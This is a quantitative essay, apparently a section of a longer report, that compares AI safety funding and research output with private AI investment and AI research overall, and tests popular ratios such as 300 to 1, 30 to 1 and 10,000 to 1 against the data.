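Private AI investment was at most $25.4 billion in 2015, so the Future of Life Institute's $7 million was at least 28 cents for every $1,000 invested that year.

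The ratio of safety funding to private AI investment roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2025, as safety funding grew about 56-fold and investment about 13-fold. For the ratio to have fallen, donors would have had to give more than $37 million in 2017, four times the estimate.

Year-to-year changes in the ratio are much less reliable. The apparent dip in 2021, for example, depends on an estimate of safety funding and on exceptionally high private investment that year.

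### The effect of falling and rising investment

Private investment fell by 22% in 2022 and by a further 8% in 2023. These declines raised the ratio without any help from donors. If safety funding had stayed at $70 million from 2021 onward, the ratio would have changed as follows:

| Year | Safety funding per $1,000 invested, if funding stayed at $70 million |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48 |
| 2022 | $0.62 |
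| 2023 | $0.67 |
| 2024 | $0.46 |
| 2025 | $0.20 |

In this example, safety funding stays constant, but the ratio rises by 39% in two years and then falls by 70% in the next two.

The ratio of safety funding to private AI investment rose from about $0.48 in 2021 to $1.10 in 2023. If investment had stayed at its 2021 level, the ratio would have reached only $0.79, so half of the increase came from the fall in investment and half from growth in safety funding.

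Mixing editions of the AI Index can hide this decline. Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* reported $91.9 billion for 2022, and HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024) reported $95.99 billion for 2023. Comparing the two figures makes investment appear to have risen by 4% in 2023, although it fell.

Private AI investment rose by 127.5% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so safety funding had to reach 2.275 times its 2024 level to keep the ratio steady. Coefficient's commitments grew only 2.09-fold, from $168 million to $351 million, so they fell relative to investment, from $1.11 to $1.02 per $1,000 invested. Coefficient would have had to commit $382 million to keep pace.

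Mixing sources changes that conclusion. 80,000 Hours says Coefficient gave over $400 million in 2025, but Coefficient supplied that figure privately, and it probably covers more kinds of work than the $168 million figure for 2024. Comparing $400 million with $168 million gives growth of 138%, which makes the ratio of safety funding to private AI investment appear to rise.

For all funders together, the ratio fell from $1.52 to $1.45, which is well within the margin of error. The true fall may have been larger, because the 2024 total omits three funders that the 2025 total includes. If those three gave $50 million in each year, the ratio fell from $1.85 to $1.45.

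Averaging over three years reduces the effect of these swings. Donors gave about $0.83 per $1,000 invested in 2021–2023 and $1.41 in 2023–2025, an increase of 70%.

The ratio of safety funding to private AI investment will probably rise in 2026. If donors commit the expected $1.78 billion, private investment would have to exceed $1.2 trillion for the ratio to fall below its 2025 level. If half of the $1.78 billion is for later years and isn't counted, the threshold drops to about $615 billion. Private investment could plausibly reach that in 2026, since it would need to grow by less than it did in 2025.

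### The dispute over $2.879 billion

Some critics think AI safety is already richly funded. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture, put the field's total funding at $2.879 billion, compared with her earlier total of more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

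The total is believable. The yearly estimates in the ratio table add up to almost $1.1 billion, and adding three-quarters of the money expected in 2026 would bring the sum to about $2.4 billion. The table has no estimates for 2018 and 2020. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, estimates that all philanthropic funding for AI safety came to less than $5 billion by mid-2026.

But this total combines many years of giving, so it can't show what safety groups have had to spend in a typical year. Donors gave only about $500 million in 2025, and more than half of the total may date from 2026 alone. Large grants made in 2026 will also pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

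It also combines different kinds of work. Fortune describes Weiss-Blatt's earlier research as a map of think tanks, nonprofits and futurists, including hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. Coefficient's grants also pay for laboratory-style research, data on AI progress and university scholarships. Moskovitz may fund both a researcher who studies deception in language models and a campaigner who wants to halt their development, but only the campaigner's work is clearly evidence for Sacks's claim. The donors on Weiss-Blatt's earlier list included Bankman-Fried, whose promised grants were only partly paid.

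Defenders of the field reply that investment in AI is far larger than Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.879 billion. Private AI investment from 2017 to 2025 was about $1,060 billion, or 368 times her total. OpenAI's $40 billion fundraising in March 2025 was about 14 times her total.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that safety is well funded compared with the industry it studies, but a weaker one to Sacks, whose claim was about public opinion. Investors' money mostly pays for chips, staff and acquisitions, and very little goes to persuading voters or politicians. A fair test of his claim would compare what each side spends on advocacy.

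In American electoral politics, the two sides are far closer in funding than a ratio of $1.45 to $1,000 would suggest. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at the end of June. The comparison is partial because the first figure is money spent and the second is money remaining.

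Another widely circulated total is much less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, claimed in a report that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post presented this as spending by AI "doomers". The figure exceeds 80,000 Hours' upper limit for the whole field but is close to the $6 billion that Coefficient had given to all causes, more than half of which went to work unrelated to AI safety. The report therefore appears to include grants for causes such as global health and animal welfare.

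Comparing total safety funding with total private AI investment doesn't show whether the safety field has enough money. Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded" in October 2025 and said it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's next-best AI grants. Coefficient was trying to recruit those donors, so it had a reason to stress the need. Its own commitments have since grown much larger, and the best remaining opportunities may now be less valuable.

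### What the ratio can show

The change in the ratio of safety grants to private AI investment over several years shows whether grants are growing as fast as investment. Grants clearly grew faster between 2017 and 2025, though from almost nothing.

The ratio doesn't measure the balance between safety and capabilities research, because investment is not the same as research spending. The safety figure also omits company safety teams, government institutes and most university research, so the ratio of safety to capabilities research spending could be many times higher than $1.45 to $1,000.

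A small amount of private AI investment also funds safety work. Theorem, which develops ways to check that AI-written code is correct, began as a nonprofit with support from Open Philanthropy and is now a start-up with commercial investors. If more safety groups make that change, more safety funding will be counted as private AI investment.

Part of the gap between safety funding and AI investment reflects a shortage of people who can assess proposals, so a low ratio does not necessarily mean that donors are unwilling to give. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants. With $500 million to distribute in 2025, each would have handled an average of $8–17 million. In 2026 the average would be $30–60 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that when the organisation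 hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars in grants are usually delayed by another year.

The meaning of the ratio may also change as AI companies' owners become major donors. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of that a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion, and 5% of that $37 billion would roughly match all the safety funding expected in 2026.

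Most of this wealth consists of shares in the two companies. TNW notes that a fall in the shares' value would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just when the case for scrutiny might be stronger. Such a fall would probably reduce private investment too, so the ratio between safety funding and private investment could stay the same even if safety groups lost much of their income. Analysts should therefore report the dollar amount of safety funding as well as the ratio.

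## Testing whether jumps after milestones only tracked the growth of AI

The number of AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2024, as researchers reacted to ChatGPT. The conferences grew by only 78%, so the growth of AI research explains a small part of the jump. The evidence for other milestones is less clear. There is too little data to judge AlphaGo or GPT-3, and safety's share has kept rising since the first reasoning models, but without a distinct new jump.

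### The test

If safety's share was already rising before a milestone, it would probably have gone on rising without it. A fair test therefore compares the share's growth before and after:

1. Choose a yearly count of safety work and a count of AI as a whole, preferably from the same source and edition.
2. Divide the first by the second to get safety's share for each year.
3. Find the first year in which a reaction to the milestone could appear in full.
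4. Compare the share's growth before the milestone with its growth afterwards, both as a multiple and in percentage points.
5. Repeat the calculation with another measure of AI.
6. Check whether other parts of AI, such as computer vision or AI ethics, grew as fast over the same years.

The third step depends on submission deadlines. ICLR takes papers around September for the following year's conference, ICML around January and NeurIPS around May. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after the ICLR 2023 deadline and two months before the ICML 2023 deadline. Researchers had at least six months to react before all three deadlines for the first time with the 2024 conferences. The first such year was 2017 for AlphaGo, 2022 for GPT-3 and 2026 for reasoning models. Staff counts may need a longer gap, because an organisation often has to win a grant before it can recruit.

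The next table applies the first four steps to the conference tracker in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Each period runs from the last year before the milestone to the first full year after it.

| Milestone | Period | Growth in all papers | Growth in safety papers | Growth in safety's share | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.3 |
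| ChatGPT | 2022–2024 | 1.8-fold | 7.7-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2 |
| Reasoning models | 2024–2026 | NeurIPS 2026 missing | NeurIPS 2026 missing | 2.0-fold | 4.2 |

Testing a year without a milestone also helps. Safety's share in the tracker doubled between 2019 and 2020, as the count rose from 9 papers to 26, although nearly all the authors had written their papers before GPT-3 appeared. A series that small can jump by chance, so a jump after a famous result is weak evidence that the result caused it.

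### AlphaGo and GPT-3

No safety series has yearly figures from both before and after AlphaGo's match in March 2016 that can be compared with figures for AI as a whole. The 2025 edition of Our World in Data's series on AI publications goes back far enough, to 2014, two years earlier than the current edition. But the safety counts start too late, in 2017 for the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), 2019 for the conference tracker and 2020 for Silva. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that the leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety, so analysts can't simply count the papers in an existing category.

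The figures that cover the years before and after the 2016 match are indirect. Ethics-related titles probably made up a smaller share of AI conference papers in 2020 than in 2015, but this is weak evidence about safety research and doesn't show what happened in 2016.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists when safety organisations were founded. Its fitted growth rate of 24% a year implies about ten technical organisations in 2016, with two or three new ones a year, so one extra founding would look like a surge. The Future of Life Institute made its first large set of grants in 2015, before the AlphaGo match, so the match can't have prompted them.

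AI research was also speeding up before AlphaGo won. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from 13 leading conferences since 2000 and found that output accelerated after 2015 in all five subfields studied. It suggests that deep learning and larger datasets drove the change. A rise in safety work around 2016 could be credited to AlphaGo only if it exceeded this general acceleration, and the data are too sparse to tell whether it did.

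An analyst could improve on this by using ETO's free dataset to count AI and safety articles for each year from 2013 to 2019, after checking samples from each year by hand.

There is better data for GPT-3, but still too little to show whether the safety share rose after its release. The tracker's shares for 2020 and 2022 are based on only 26 and 48 safety papers. Given the random variation in counts that small, the true change in the share could be anything from a 16% fall to more than a doubling.

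Silva's totals imply 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 together, or 0.74% of accepted papers, up from 0.49% in 2020. Responsible AI's share of papers rose by about a sixth between 2020 and 2022. All three series went up, so safety research may well have grown a little faster than AI research as a whole in these years.

But none of them shows that GPT-3 made a difference. Silva has no earlier year for comparison. The tracker has only 2019, and the share grew faster after that year than it did after GPT-3. Charitable funding, by contrast, fell relative to private AI investment between 2019 and 2021. There is again too little data to tell whether GPT-3 had an effect, though a jump as large as the one after ChatGPT would have been visible.

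### ChatGPT

Safety's share in the tracker rose by 59% in 2023, when only some authors had time to react, and by 172% in 2024. Silva's count, which covers ten conferences, rose by 168% in 2024.

If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the tracker's three conferences would have accepted 136 safety papers in 2024. They accepted 370, which was 4.2% of the total. The earlier trend can't explain the difference. The share grew by about 42% a year from 2019 to 2022, and two more years at that rate would have brought it to 1.9% in 2024. Measuring the growth rate from 2020 instead, because the 2019 count was tiny, gives 1.3%.

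Labelling errors are also unlikely to explain the whole jump, because the language model that sorted the papers would have had to miss almost two-thirds of the safety papers from 2023 and none from 2024.

The result is weaker with a narrower measure of AI. Publications on generative AI grew about 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the tracker's safety papers grew 3.7-fold, a gain of roughly 40% relative to generative AI. This comparison is rough because it compares conference papers with a database count taken from two editions of the AI Index, but it suggests that much of safety's gain on AI as a whole came from studying the fastest-growing part of AI.

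Responsible AI shows no jump, and its share of papers fell in 2024. Stanford HAI's topic counts show how this could happen while narrow safety research was growing quickly. The next table divides each topic's count by the total number of papers at the six conferences. Some papers are counted under more than one topic.

| Topic | Papers, 2023 | Papers, 2024 | Share, 2023 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
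| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 2.5% | 1.6% |

Security and safety gained, but transparency and privacy lost about as much as the other two topics gained. Responsible AI's share can therefore stay flat while one part of it rises sharply.

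In the same table, fairness and bias grew just as fast as security and safety in 2024, which weakens the case that ChatGPT had a special effect on safety. Silva's data cast doubt on the full size of the fairness increase. Fairness stayed near 40% of Silva's ethics class, which stayed between 5% and 7% of papers, so a rise that large would require ethics to go from the bottom of its range to the top in one year. Stanford HAI's keyword list includes "bias" but lacks some newer safety terms, so it could exaggerate the growth of fairness and understate that of safety.

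Funding is harder to test because private AI investment fell in 2022 and 2023, which by itself raised the ratio of safety funding to investment. Comparing 2021 with 2024 removes most of that effect, since investment was only 4% higher in 2024. Safety funding per $1,000 of investment roughly tripled between those years, from about $0.48 to $1.52. With the highest estimate for 2021, the increase was about 2.5-fold.

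Giving therefore grew faster than investment. But the FTX Future Fund made its promises before ChatGPT's release, and the ratio of giving to investment had already doubled between 2017 and 2019 before falling back. The ratio was too irregular before ChatGPT to show whether ChatGPT sped up giving.

The data show that narrow safety research at the main conferences grew much more than AI did, but they show no such rise for responsible AI. Funding also rose, though the timing doesn't clearly point to ChatGPT as the cause.

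### Growth in other subfields

Safety research grew faster than three other AI subfields, which makes its gain on the whole field more meaningful. Between 2017 and 2022, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), safety articles grew by 315% worldwide, compared with 121% for computer vision, 104% for language processing, 54% for robotics and 121% for AI research as a whole. ETO's *Research Almanac* (2024) later raised the figure for AI research as a whole to 132%. If the safety figure stayed the same, the revision would reduce safety's growth relative to AI research from 88% to 79%, which is too little to change the comparison.

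ETO's newer figures cover 2019 to 2024, which includes the first two years after ChatGPT. ETO's *AI safety* page gives no worldwide growth rate, but readers can compare it country by country with the matching pages on large language models, computer vision, robotics and language processing, the older and wider field of getting computers to handle human language.

| Country | AI safety | Large language models | Computer vision | Language processing | Robotics |
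|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 288% | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| China | 365% | 691% | 101% | 71% | 86% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 464% | 37% | 14% | 26% |
| Germany | 139% | 476% | 46% | −1% | 17% |
| Japan | 130% | 267% | 22% | −19% | 1% |
| India | 1,481% | 1,079% | 164% | 150% | 80% |

Safety research grew faster than all three established subfields in all six countries. Research on large language models grew faster than safety research in every country except India, where safety began with only 50 or 60 articles. The ratio of safety articles to language-model articles fell by 57% in the United States and by 41% in China. This ratio is not a share, because ETO's safety category includes a lot of work on other kinds of AI.

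Articles on other topics also increased quickly over the same years. According to ETO, the number published worldwide rose by 213% for AI in medicine and by 165% for autonomous systems. The number of articles on a topic can evidently triple in five years without a surge of alarm about AI.

ETO compares only the first and last years of each period, so its growth rates can't show when a jump took place. ETO did report an especially large rise in safety articles in 2023, but its growth rate for 2018–2023 was 312%, almost the same as the 315% for 2017–2022. If the two editions were comparable, those rates would mean that the number of safety articles grew no faster in 2023 than in 2018. The editions are not fully comparable, since ETO keeps adding older articles, but the two rates don't support the idea of a break in 2023.

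The conference data collected by Li and colleagues can't fully supply the yearly detail that ETO lacks, because they include papers only up to the middle of 2024. The missing months probably explain why papers in all five subfields appear to peak in 2023, which would make safety's rise in 2024 look even more unusual. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the number of accepted papers grew by 35% in 2024 and 38% in 2025.

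The dataset has other gaps. It contains 7,280 language-processing papers from 25 years at three conferences, while Silva counted 7,643 at the same three in 2020–2023. Part of the difference arises because Li and colleagues left out short papers and posters. Their work shows that AI's subfields tended to speed up together, but it can't be used to measure how much faster safety grew, especially since none of the five subfields is safety or ethics.

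AI ethics is the closest comparison group, because its researchers also study harm from AI and often publish at the same conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, Silva's safety share grew 13-fold while the ethics share grew only 1.3-fold, from 4.6% to 6.0%, so whatever caused safety's growth did not affect all research on AI's harms equally.

### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, just before the deadline for ICLR 2025. Safety's share in the tracker kept rising in 2025 and 2026, so safety research continued to grow faster than AI research overall.

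Whether the share's growth sped up depends on how you measure it. The share grew much more slowly as a multiple, doubling from 2024 to 2026 after growing 4.3-fold over the previous two years. In percentage points it grew somewhat faster, by 4.2 compared with 3.2. The two measures agreed after ChatGPT but disagree here, and neither result is convincing when the other contradicts it, because multiples naturally shrink as a share gets larger and point gains naturally grow if a field expands by a steady percentage.

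Stanford HAI's security and safety category lost share in 2025, and AI safety funding barely changed relative to AI investment. The evidence suggests that AI safety kept growing faster than the AI field after reasoning models appeared, but with no clear jump linked to them.

Even a clear jump would be hard to attribute to one release, because the effects of milestones overlap more when they come closer together. A student who turned to safety in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT might publish a first paper in 2025 or 2026, when the reaction to reasoning models should also appear.

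It is too early to tell whether agents led to a jump in safety work beyond the growth of AI. Companies released them gradually during 2025 and 2026, and many of the resulting papers won't appear before 2027. The number of safety organisations seems to level off in 2025 in McAleese's data, but according to a comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, this is because the list dates from September and omits organisations founded later that year. Donors expect to commit far more money in 2026 than in 2025, but without a figure for private investment in 2026, this increase can't be compared with the growth of AI investment.

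### Other causes of the rise after ChatGPT

A rising share shows that safety grew faster than AI, but it doesn't explain why. Several other things changed in 2022 and 2023. Some had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Others were partly reactions to it, so ChatGPT may have affected research through them.

New funding belongs partly to the first group. Papers funded by the FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants would have come out in 2023 and 2024, when a reaction to ChatGPT would also appear. The timing can't separate the two, but the number of papers gives some guidance. The number of safety papers in the tracker rose by 269 in 2024. Even if all 120 papers that acknowledged Coefficient Giving over the eight years had appeared in 2024, they would account for less than half of that increase. Grants may also have helped in ways that acknowledgements don't record, such as by paying for courses that introduced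 newcomers to the field.

Prominent scientists also spoke publicly about extreme risks in 2023. Silva cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told Rolling Stone that AI replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar argument that June. Such statements could help explain why safety grew and ethics didn't.

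But the statements were about catastrophe, and only about 1% of Silva's safety papers deal mainly with the topics closest to it. The statements may have made safety a more respectable subject without determining what researchers studied.

Government institutes probably came too late to start the jump. Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute only in November 2023, after the deadline for ICLR 2024. If the tracker's three conferences had similar safety shares in 2024, the jump appeared in papers submitted to ICLR before the institute existed. Separate yearly shares for each conference would show whether they did. More countries have since set up institutes, according to Stanford HAI, and these may have contributed to later growth.

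The content of the papers best fits the explanation that language models made safety experiments much easier to run. A university group could test a chatbot over the internet, or download a smaller model and examine it directly. In Silva's data, 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, 21% design attacks, and only about 1% study people.

Research that can be done without an AI model hardly grew. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions, had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. If concern about AI had been the only cause of the growth in safety research, this work should have grown too.

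Easier experiments can't be the whole explanation, because ethics researchers had the same tools and their field didn't grow much. The new models did change what these researchers studied. Silva found that papers on race and generative models rose from 1 in 2020 to about 37 in 2025, more than half of that year's race-focused papers. But race-focused work stayed at 5–7% of ethics research.

Part of the rise in AI safety research may also come from groups that switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models. This switch added them to Silva's safety count even though their aims hadn't changed. Tracking individual authors from 2020 to 2025 would show how many of the new safety researchers made this switch and how many came from work unrelated to AI's failures.

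## Checking the ratios quoted in public debate

People who argue that the world neglects AI safety often quote a single ratio. The best-known ratios range from 30:1 to 10,000:1, partly because some compare people and others compare money. The two headcount ratios, both from March 2023, were defensible guesses at the time. The 10,000:1 spending ratio is too high for every year since 2017 that has a usable estimate of donations, unless "safety" means something much narrower than the work donors pay for.

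### Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1

On 29 March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He wrote that the world had "plausibly 100,000 ML capabilities researchers" and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 300 to 1.

The figure of 300 came from a post about full-time technical safety researchers, and it matches McAleese's count for 2022. Aschenbrenner found it plausible "if we're counting generously". He extrapolated the figure of 100,000 from the machine learning conference ICML, which reported about 30,000 attendees in 2021.

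ICML's 2021 attendance was a poor starting point because it included online visitors. Aschenbrenner's total was a little over three times that attendance. Applying the same method to the 9,100 people who attended in 2024 gives about 30,000 researchers, or 100 for each of his 300 safety researchers. Still, his total of 100,000 had some support. Todd had also put the number of people working on capabilities above 100,000, and about 184,700 people posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2022.

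The essay also describes the 100,000 first as capabilities researchers and later as everyone who does research on machine learning or AI. The second group includes people who study medical scans or the fairness of lending software, few of whom are trying to build more powerful general-purpose systems. In a reply, one reader used the same number for an even broader group, "AI researchers, devs, and entrepreneurs".

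The next table shows the ratio recalculated with 300 technical safety researchers for 2022 and 620 for 2025, the number of full-time equivalents that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives for active organisations.

| Who counts as an AI researcher | Ratio in 2022 | Ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 39 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| Aschenbrenner's method, using attendance at one conference | 330 to 1 (ICML 2021) | 140 to 1 (NeurIPS 2025) |
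| Authors of computer science papers on arXiv | 620 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| AI developers in the United States | | 840 to 1 |

Aschenbrenner's ratio of 300 to 1 is within the range for 2022. The drop from 330 to 140 in the second row comes partly from the change of conference and the end of online attendance, so it doesn't show that safety caught up.

Aschenbrenner gave a second ratio, 57 to 1, for OpenAI, based on roughly 400 staff and about 7 people on the scalable alignment team. This compares one safety team with all the company's employees, including its lawyers and recruiters. It counts too few safety staff and too many other staff, and both errors make safety look smaller. He noted that OpenAI had fewer than 400 researchers.

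### The 30 to 1 gap

Five days before Aschenbrenner's essay, a much smaller ratio reached a large audience through the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a recorded talk released on 24 March. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the center, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, had given the talk shortly before the release of GPT-4.

In the transcript of the talk by Harris and Raskin, Harris describes a "30 to one gap" between people "building and doing gain of function research on AIs" and people who work on safety. In biology, gain of function experiments give an organism new abilities, for example by making a virus spread more easily. Harris gives no source for the number, and the nonprofit's written summary of the talk mentions only a shortage of safety researchers.

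Without a source for Harris's ratio of 30 to 1, we can only infer what he was comparing. If he had the usual figure of 300 safety researchers in mind, he was comparing them with about 9,000 people. That is far below 100,000 but fairly close to the roughly 11,800 people who wrote NeurIPS papers in 2022. He may therefore have meant researchers at the leading edge, while Aschenbrenner meant the whole of machine learning. If so, the two ratios don't conflict, and the current equivalent of Harris's is about 41 to 1.

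But a ratio of 30 to 1 also means that safety makes up 3.2% of the total, which is close to its share of AI articles in 2022 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data. A count of papers could therefore have produced the same ratio. When several unrelated measures are close to a round figure, a match with one of them doesn't show where the figure came from.

### Russell's spending ratio

People attribute a much larger ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In the usual version, the world spends about 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. In an interview published in April 2026, however, Harris credited Russell with an estimate of 2,000 to 1, according to a transcript by The Singju Post (2026).

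Harris compared money for making AI more powerful with money for making it "controllable, aligned, or safe", but he gave no amounts and no year. The ratios in his two talks, 30 and then 2,000 three years later, don't show that the gap grew, because the first compared numbers of people and the second compared dollars.

The two versions differ fivefold. To show which one fits known sums of money, the next table gives investment in AI companies divided by donations to AI safety.

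| Year | Private investment per dollar donated to safety | Corporate investment per dollar donated to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,900 | $6,000 |
| 2019 | $1,500 | $2,600 |
| 2021 | $2,100 | $5,200 |
| 2023 | $910 | $1,700 |
| 2025 | $690 | $1,200 |

Neither column comes close to 10,000, even though corporate investment includes takeovers that pay for no research. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 is about right for private investment in 2021, but it was about three times too high by 2025. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would have been right in 2025 only if donors had given $34 million, or 7% of what they actually gave.

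Planned spending on data centres doesn't support the larger figure either. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected US capital expenditure on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. The ratio of that spending to the $1.78 billion that donors are likely to commit in 2026 is about 340 to 1, or about 670 to 1 if half of the donated money is for later years.

All these calculations leave out safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, which Harris's description would include. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute and devotes 6% of it to safety, the share that Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026. That would be $600 million, more than all donors gave in 2025. For the ratio to be 2,000 to 1, capabilities spending would have to be at least $1.2 trillion. Even a modest safety share at one large company would therefore make a ratio in the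 thousands hard to defend.

Harris compared the gap to making a car go 2,000 times faster without steering it. The comparison holds only if spending measures both speed and control. Much AI spending goes to chips and buildings, and steering is a small part of a real car's price. Very uneven spending might still leave AI dangerously hard to control, but the ratio alone doesn't prove that.

Russell's own views complicate any ratio of this kind. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap" because it suggests that one group builds a system and another then has to fix it. He compared that job to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He would rather developers designed systems they could prove safe, and he thinks all of AI should become more like aviation or nuclear power.

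If AI developers took this advice, much of their safety work would become part of ordinary engineering. A company that built safety into every stage of its work might report almost no separate safety spending, and its ratio would look very poor. The ratio is more informative while companies treat safety as a separate activity, as most do now.

### Other spending ratios

Smaller ratios have circulated for just as long. *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, a 2017 discussion, puts funding for AI research at "something like 100 times" funding for safety research. It argues that it would be strange to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure the project does what it should, since engineers treat "building bridges that don't fall down" as part of building bridges.

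Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, so a ratio of 100 to 1 implies AI research funding of about $900 million. Private investors alone put almost 29 times that amount into AI companies that year. The ratio could be right for research grants, but it is far too low for AI investment.

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an appeal for more alignment funding, gives a ratio of 1,000 to 1 for capabilities spending to alignment spending. Of the round numbers quoted, this is the closest to the 2025 ratio of private investment to donations, which was about 690 to 1. But private investment is not the same as capabilities spending, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

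One reference site puts the ratio of AI spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1 on one page and between 100 to 1 and 150 to 1 on another. With $345 billion of private AI investment in 2025, the first ratio implies $34 million for safety and the second implies between $2.3 billion and $3.4 billion. The pages may differ because one counts a small group of alignment projects and the other includes companies' safety teams, or because they use different measures of AI spending. A writer who quotes one page without its definitions can make safety spending look up to 100 times larger or smaller than the other page implies.

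### The 1–3% of publications

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio and many other prominent researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety and called on companies and governments to give safety a fixed minimum share of AI research budgets. At 1–3%, there were between 32 and 99 other AI papers for each safety paper.

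The numerator and denominator match better here than in the other claims because both count publications. The range fits the Emerging Technology Observatory's often-quoted 2%, but the Observatory's latest figure is about 3%, so an up-to-date range would be higher.

The estimate is much too low for the leading machine learning conferences, where even narrow safety research now has a larger share. Bengio and his colleagues could still be right, because their claim was about AI publications in general.

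A bigger problem is that the article is about extreme risks, but the counts that give a share of 2% or 3% use the broad sense of safety. The share of research on extreme risks must therefore be smaller. Most of the other ratios mislead in the opposite direction, by making safety look too small.

### Ord's ice cream

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure its own technologies don't destroy it. Ord was writing about engineered diseases and other dangers as well as AI, though people sometimes repeat the comparison as a statement about AI safety. The protective spending he describes is therefore broader than AI safety, and he compares it with spending on ice cream rather than on AI.

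Ord used an estimate of about $60 billion for the world's ice cream market in 2018. That is 120 times the donations to AI safety in 2025 and probably about 34 times those in 2026. His comparison still holds for AI safety alone, and would hold even if donors gave ten times as much as they did in 2025. For companies' own spending to match the ice cream estimate, 2,400 firms would each have to spend $25 million a year on responsible AI.

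Ord's comparison with ice cream spending conveys a sense of priorities, since most readers think survival matters more than ice cream. It can't show whether safety is keeping pace with AI, because the ice cream market doesn't grow when AI does. If safety funding doubled while AI investment rose tenfold, the comparison would suggest progress even though safety funding had fallen relative to AI investment.

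### Narrow safety against all of AI

Critics object that most of these ratios divide a narrow count of safety work by a very wide count of AI work. For example, Aschenbrenner's 100,000 includes researchers who improve software for reading X-rays. Researchers who keep that software from failing on unusual patients are doing safety work in the broad sense, but they are also counted in the 100,000 and not in the 300.

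Conference papers show how much this choice matters, because the same lists of accepted papers can supply several numerators.

| What counts as safety | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|
| Broad safety, 2025 | 7 |
| Narrow safety, 2026 | 11 |
| Narrow safety, 2019–2026 | 23 |
| The same, without alignment training, interpretability and adversarial robustness | 60 |
| Only dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, control, and biological risk | 550 |

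The first row comes from Chalkidis and Søgaard and the others from the conference tracker. The first three rows differ partly because they cover different years. The last three rows cover the same papers from the same years, so the change in ratio from 23:1 to 550:1 comes entirely from the definition.

People who favour the large ratios reply that the wide counts include work that wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner made this argument even about the 300 researchers. He wrote that training on human feedback works for current models but will probably fail once people can no longer judge a model's output. In his example, a future GPT-7 is asked to help run a business and produces a plan too complicated for anyone to tell whether it breaks the law. He thought much of the theoretical research had little to do with real models, and that most of the remaining researchers were doing loosely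 related work and hoping it would help.

Some researchers would count even fewer people. PulseAugur's *AI safety community focuses little on core alignment research* summarises a post in which Chi Nguyen argues that almost nobody works on alignment itself. It names the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent and some researchers associated with Google DeepMind and Berkeley, but gives no clear total. If there were 50 such people, there would be about 6,000 arXiv computer science authors for each of them.

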